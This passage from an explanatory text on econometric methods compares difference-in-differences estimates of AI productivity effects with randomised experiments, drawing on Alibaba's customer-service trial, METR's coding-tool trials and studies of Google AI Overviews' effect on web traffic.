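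### Choosing a method for the concern

The right method depends on what might have made the groups' trends differ.

| Concern | Method | What the researcher must defend |
|---|---|---|
| A steady drift | Extrapolating each group's path | The drift would have continued at the same rate |
| A drift that may not last | Prior beliefs, updated with earlier data | The prior gives realistic probabilities to later changes |
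| A one-off shock that also hit people without the product | Triple differences | It changed both gaps by the same amount |
| A one-off shock that hit groups with different force | Bracketing | The treated group's exposure lies between the controls' |
| Recurring shocks that affect units differently | Synthetic control or synthetic difference-in-differences | The treated unit would have responded as the weighted controls did |
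| A named confounder that nobody measured | Confounder-strength bounds | The limit on its strength is realistic |

Most of these methods cannot account for a merchant who starts to expand in the month of adoption. Confounder-strength bounds can at least show how closely plans to expand would have to be linked to adoption and growth to explain the result. Surveying merchants about their plans before the rollout would help more, because researchers could then compare adopters with non-adopters who had the same plans.

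## How the estimates compare with randomised experiments

A company that picks by lottery who gets a product first doesn't have to argue for parallel trends, because treatment doesn't depend on how a person's outcome would have changed without the product. The differential trend δ averages zero over all possible draws of the lottery, whether we measure outcomes in levels, logs or any other scale.

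A single random assignment may still put more fast learners in the treated group than in the control group. The standard error accounts for this chance imbalance, but not for managers choosing fast learners on purpose.

### Why experimenters still use difference-in-differences

Randomised groups also start at the same level on average, so an experimenter could simply compare them after the rollout. Difference-in-differences is often more precise because it removes lasting differences between people. Suppose each group has $n$ people, outcomes have standard deviation σ in both periods, and ρ is the correlation between a person's outcomes before and after. The variances of the two estimates are:

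$$\text{After only: } \frac{2\sigma^2}{n} \qquad\quad \text{Difference-in-differences: } \frac{4\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

Difference-in-differences is more precise only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the earlier outcome adds more noise than it removes. A regression that includes the earlier outcome as a control variable subtracts only a fraction ρ of the initial gap, which gives a variance of $2\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. In large samples, this variance is never higher than that of either alternative. The table shows standard errors for 100 support agents per group and a standard deviation of 0.5 chats an hour.

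| Correlation ρ | After only | Difference-in-differences | Earlier outcome as a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.084 | 0.067 |
| 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.042 |

In a randomised experiment, all three methods estimate the same effect, so the analyst can choose the most precise one. Without randomisation, the methods require different assumptions, and the most precise one may be the most biased.

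### The Alibaba customer-service experiment

Ni and colleagues used difference-in-differences in this way in the Alibaba experiment described earlier. The company assigned access to the AI assistant at random, by ID number, among agents in their first year in the job. The records cover the four weeks before 23 January 2024, when no agent had access, and the four weeks of the trial. Before the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 24 characteristics. The regression includes a constant for each agent and one for each day.

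| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Share of chats followed by a repeat contact within three days | No significant change | No significant change |

Customers came back with the same problem after 38% of chats, and the assistant did not reduce that share. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant helped agents diagnose problems and write replies, but Alibaba's rules about what agents could offer stayed the same. Customers got the same solutions slightly faster and rated the service more highly.

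A weaker comparison would have overstated the effect in this experiment. Among agents with access, the average chat shortened by 5%, from 534 seconds to 508, but the estimated effect of access was only 1.1%. Most of these agents had started four or five months earlier and were probably still getting faster, and the Chinese New Year holiday fell during the trial. A researcher who had compared them with experienced agents whose chats stayed the same length would have attributed the whole 5% fall to access, more than four times the experimental estimate.

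#### Results for the best and worst agents

Ni and colleagues also divided agents into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. They estimate that access raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest group and lowered them by 0.28 in the highest.

These estimates are less reliable than the averages. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so an agent's earlier rating is partly luck. The lowest ratings therefore tend to rise and the highest tend to fall, with or without AI. Comparing treated and control agents within the same rating group removes this problem, but comparing the best-rated treated agents with all the controls does not.

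In the highest group, treated agents' average rating fell by 0.16. The estimated effect of −0.28 implies it would have risen by 0.12 without the assistant, but the ratings of agents selected for high ratings would normally fall. The regression could have produced this estimate if it used the same day constants for all five groups or weighted agents differently from the published averages. The assistant may have harmed the best agents less than the estimate suggests, or not at all.

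#### Comparison with the earlier customer-support study

The 1.1% fall in chat length at Alibaba is small compared with the 15% gain in resolved chats an hour that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated without full randomisation, but we can't attribute the difference to bias because the settings also differed. The agents in Brynjolfsson's study gave technical support in long, complex chats, while Alibaba's handled refunds and deliveries in chats of about eight minutes. The AI assistants used different models, and Alibaba's agents used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats.

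### Coding tools: Cursor and METR's trials

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, submitted 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%.

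When developers in the experiment could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, which He and colleagues linked to 28.6% more lines of code on GitHub. Both this increase and the experiment's slowdown could be correct. If tasks take 19% longer and working hours stay the same, a developer who writes 53% more lines per task will still produce 28.6% more lines overall (1.19 × 1.286 ≈ 1.53). Developers may also have worked longer hours after adopting Cursor.

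| | Cursor projects on GitHub | METR's 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Half the projects had three or fewer contributors | Experienced developers on mature projects |
| Outcome | Code added and commits per month | Time per task |
| Comparison | Cursor against whatever tools other projects used | AI allowed against no AI |
| Period | Adoption from January 2024 to March 2025 | February to June 2025 |
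| Main threat | Projects adopt when they are about to be busy | Small sample |

The two studies overlap in period and product, so a change in the technology is unlikely to explain much of the gap. The differences in outcome and population could explain all of it, so we can't use the trial to determine how much of the 28.6% is bias from busy projects adopting Cursor.

In earlier research on code-completion tools, mainly GitHub Copilot, observational estimates were lower than experimental ones, whereas we would expect them to be higher if enthusiastic adopters inflated them. In the studies that He and colleagues review, field experiments at large companies found gains of 22% to 36%, while two observational studies of open-source projects found gains of 6.5% and 17.8%. The 17.8% figure comes from comparing Python packages with R packages without knowing which ones used Copilot, so it includes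 many non-users. Including them lowers the estimate, which could hide a considerable upward bias.

#### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first trial (the interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings were probably larger.

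Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they wanted to use AI on them. Others did not finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI.

Holding back tasks and abandoning them cause different problems. Suppose half of a developer's tasks take 5 hours with or without AI, and the other half take 10 hours without it and 5 with it. AI cuts the average from 7.5 hours to 5. If the developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial correctly finds no effect on those tasks but doesn't measure the effect on the rest. If the developer submits every task but abandons the ones that would take 10 hours, the completed tasks average 5 hours in both conditions. The trial again finds no effect, but this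 is wrong even for the submitted tasks, because the tasks completed with AI include both kinds, while those completed without it include only the kind that AI doesn't speed up.

Asking developers directly avoids the refusals, but they may again misjudge AI's effect on their work. In a May 2026 survey by METR, 349 technical workers reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, but METR gives reasons to doubt these estimates.

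METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone did the same task with an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI, but the result measures the gain from a better model, not from AI as a whole.

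### AI Overviews: Wikipedia and a browser experiment

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a browser extension that could remove AI Overviews from Google's results. In January 2026 they recruited desktop users in the United States and randomly assigned 374 to have AI Overviews hidden for two weeks, while 396 saw Google as usual. The extension moved the remaining results up to fill the space, and more than 95% of participants either noticed no change or were unsure.

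Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, users who saw the summary clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for users whose summaries were hidden, a reduction of 38%. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a later estimate of 39.8%. On searches without a summary, clicks did not differ significantly between the groups, as we would expect if the extension changed nothing else. Hiding summaries had no detectable effect on how often people searched.

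The 38% reduction is about seven times the 5.45% loss that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated for English Wikipedia, but it applies only to searches with a summary. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google handles about 90% of searches. If Wikipedia loses clicks at the same rate as other sites, and searches with summaries would otherwise have produced as many clicks as other searches, the experiment implies a loss of:

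$$0.38 \times 0.42 \times 0.40 \times 0.90 = 5.7\%$$

This is very close to the Wikipedia estimate, but the match is partly luck. The 42% comes from 2026, and the Wikipedia data end in December 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite audits that found summaries on about 18% of searches, which would reduce the predicted loss to 2.5%. But Google extended AI Overviews to other countries during 2024, and people often visit Wikipedia for the kind of facts a summary can provide, so exposure may have been higher than these figures.

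The two studies are therefore compatible, but their agreement doesn't show that the Wikipedia estimate is free of bias. The estimated loss depends on the control language. It is 4.8% with French articles and 16.5% with Japanese ones, though the Japanese comparison covers a shorter period. With German articles, the robust interval excludes zero only up to an M̄ of about 0.4. The experiment makes it much more believable that AI Overviews reduced Wikipedia's traffic, but it can't confirm the size of the loss.

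Several differences would remain even if we knew the exposure exactly. Agarwal and Sen paid volunteers who were active Google users on desktop computers, while Wikipedia's figures include phones. They also removed a feature that people had used for over a year, and removing a feature may not have exactly the opposite effect of introducing it.

Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned a third group of 295 people to be redirected to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were no longer a random sample. They made 0.36 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for ordinary Google users, but Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

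### Measuring the bias directly

To isolate the bias, researchers can change the control group and keep everything else fixed. They take the treated group from an experiment, replace the randomised controls with people an observational study might have used, and calculate difference-in-differences again. Let $\Delta\bar{Y}$ be a group's average change. The observational estimate minus the experimental one is:

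$$(\Delta\bar{Y}_{treated} - \Delta\bar{Y}_{observational}) - (\Delta\bar{Y}_{treated} - \Delta\bar{Y}_{randomised}) = \Delta\bar{Y}_{randomised} - \Delta\bar{Y}_{observational}$$

The treated group's change cancels out. Apart from chance differences, the randomised controls show how the treated group would have changed without the product, so the result is an estimate of δ, which an observational study alone cannot provide.

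The best-known tests of this kind concern job training. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, Robert LaLonde (1986) found that non-experimental estimates varied widely with the comparison group and method, and were often far from the experimental result. Smith and Todd (2005) studied the same programme in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* and found that difference-in-differences matching performed best of the matching methods they tried. They attribute this to the method removing lasting differences, such as those between local labour markets. The job-training estimates from Ghanem and colleagues, described earlier, were also less biased when the groups had similar earnings beforehand.

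These findings support using similar comparison groups, but they don't give a typical bias that we could subtract from a study of AI. People often enter training after their earnings fall, whereas a firm may adopt AI because it is growing, so even the direction of the bias could differ. Alibaba could run a more relevant test by using as controls the official support agents who were outside the experiment, about 84% of the total. Comparing that estimate with the experimental one would show how wrong an ordinary observational study of the same assistant would have been.

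### What experiments miss

Randomisation makes δ zero on average, but it does not remove spillovers. In the earlier example of a merchant who gains 10 orders at a rival's expense, choosing between the two by lottery would still give an estimate of 20. Spillovers can also occur when support agents share a queue of customers, or when a developer learns something from AI on one task and uses it on the next task without AI.

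Companies can reduce spillovers by randomising whole teams or cities, so that most of the people who affect one another are in the same group. But this leaves fewer independent units, which makes the estimate less precise.

An experiment on a few hundred people also can't show how a market responds when everyone gets the product. Agarwal and Sen's participants were too few to affect any publisher's income, whereas a national release could reduce advertising revenue and eventually the amount that publishers write. In software, a trial that times individual tasks can miss the extra work that faster coding creates for colleagues. Chen and Stratton followed whole firms and found such a bottleneck in code review. Comparing firms or countries can capture these wider effects, as long as the effects don't spread to the control group.

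Most experiments are also short. At Alibaba, agents' use of the assistant was still rising each day when the trial ended. The company gave it to everyone the next day, which left no control group for measuring the longer-term effect. Observational studies can continue for years, but the groups then have more time to diverge for other reasons. A company could withhold a product from a small random group for a year, but people in that group might turn to outside AI tools, and METR's second trial suggests that many developers would refuse to take part.
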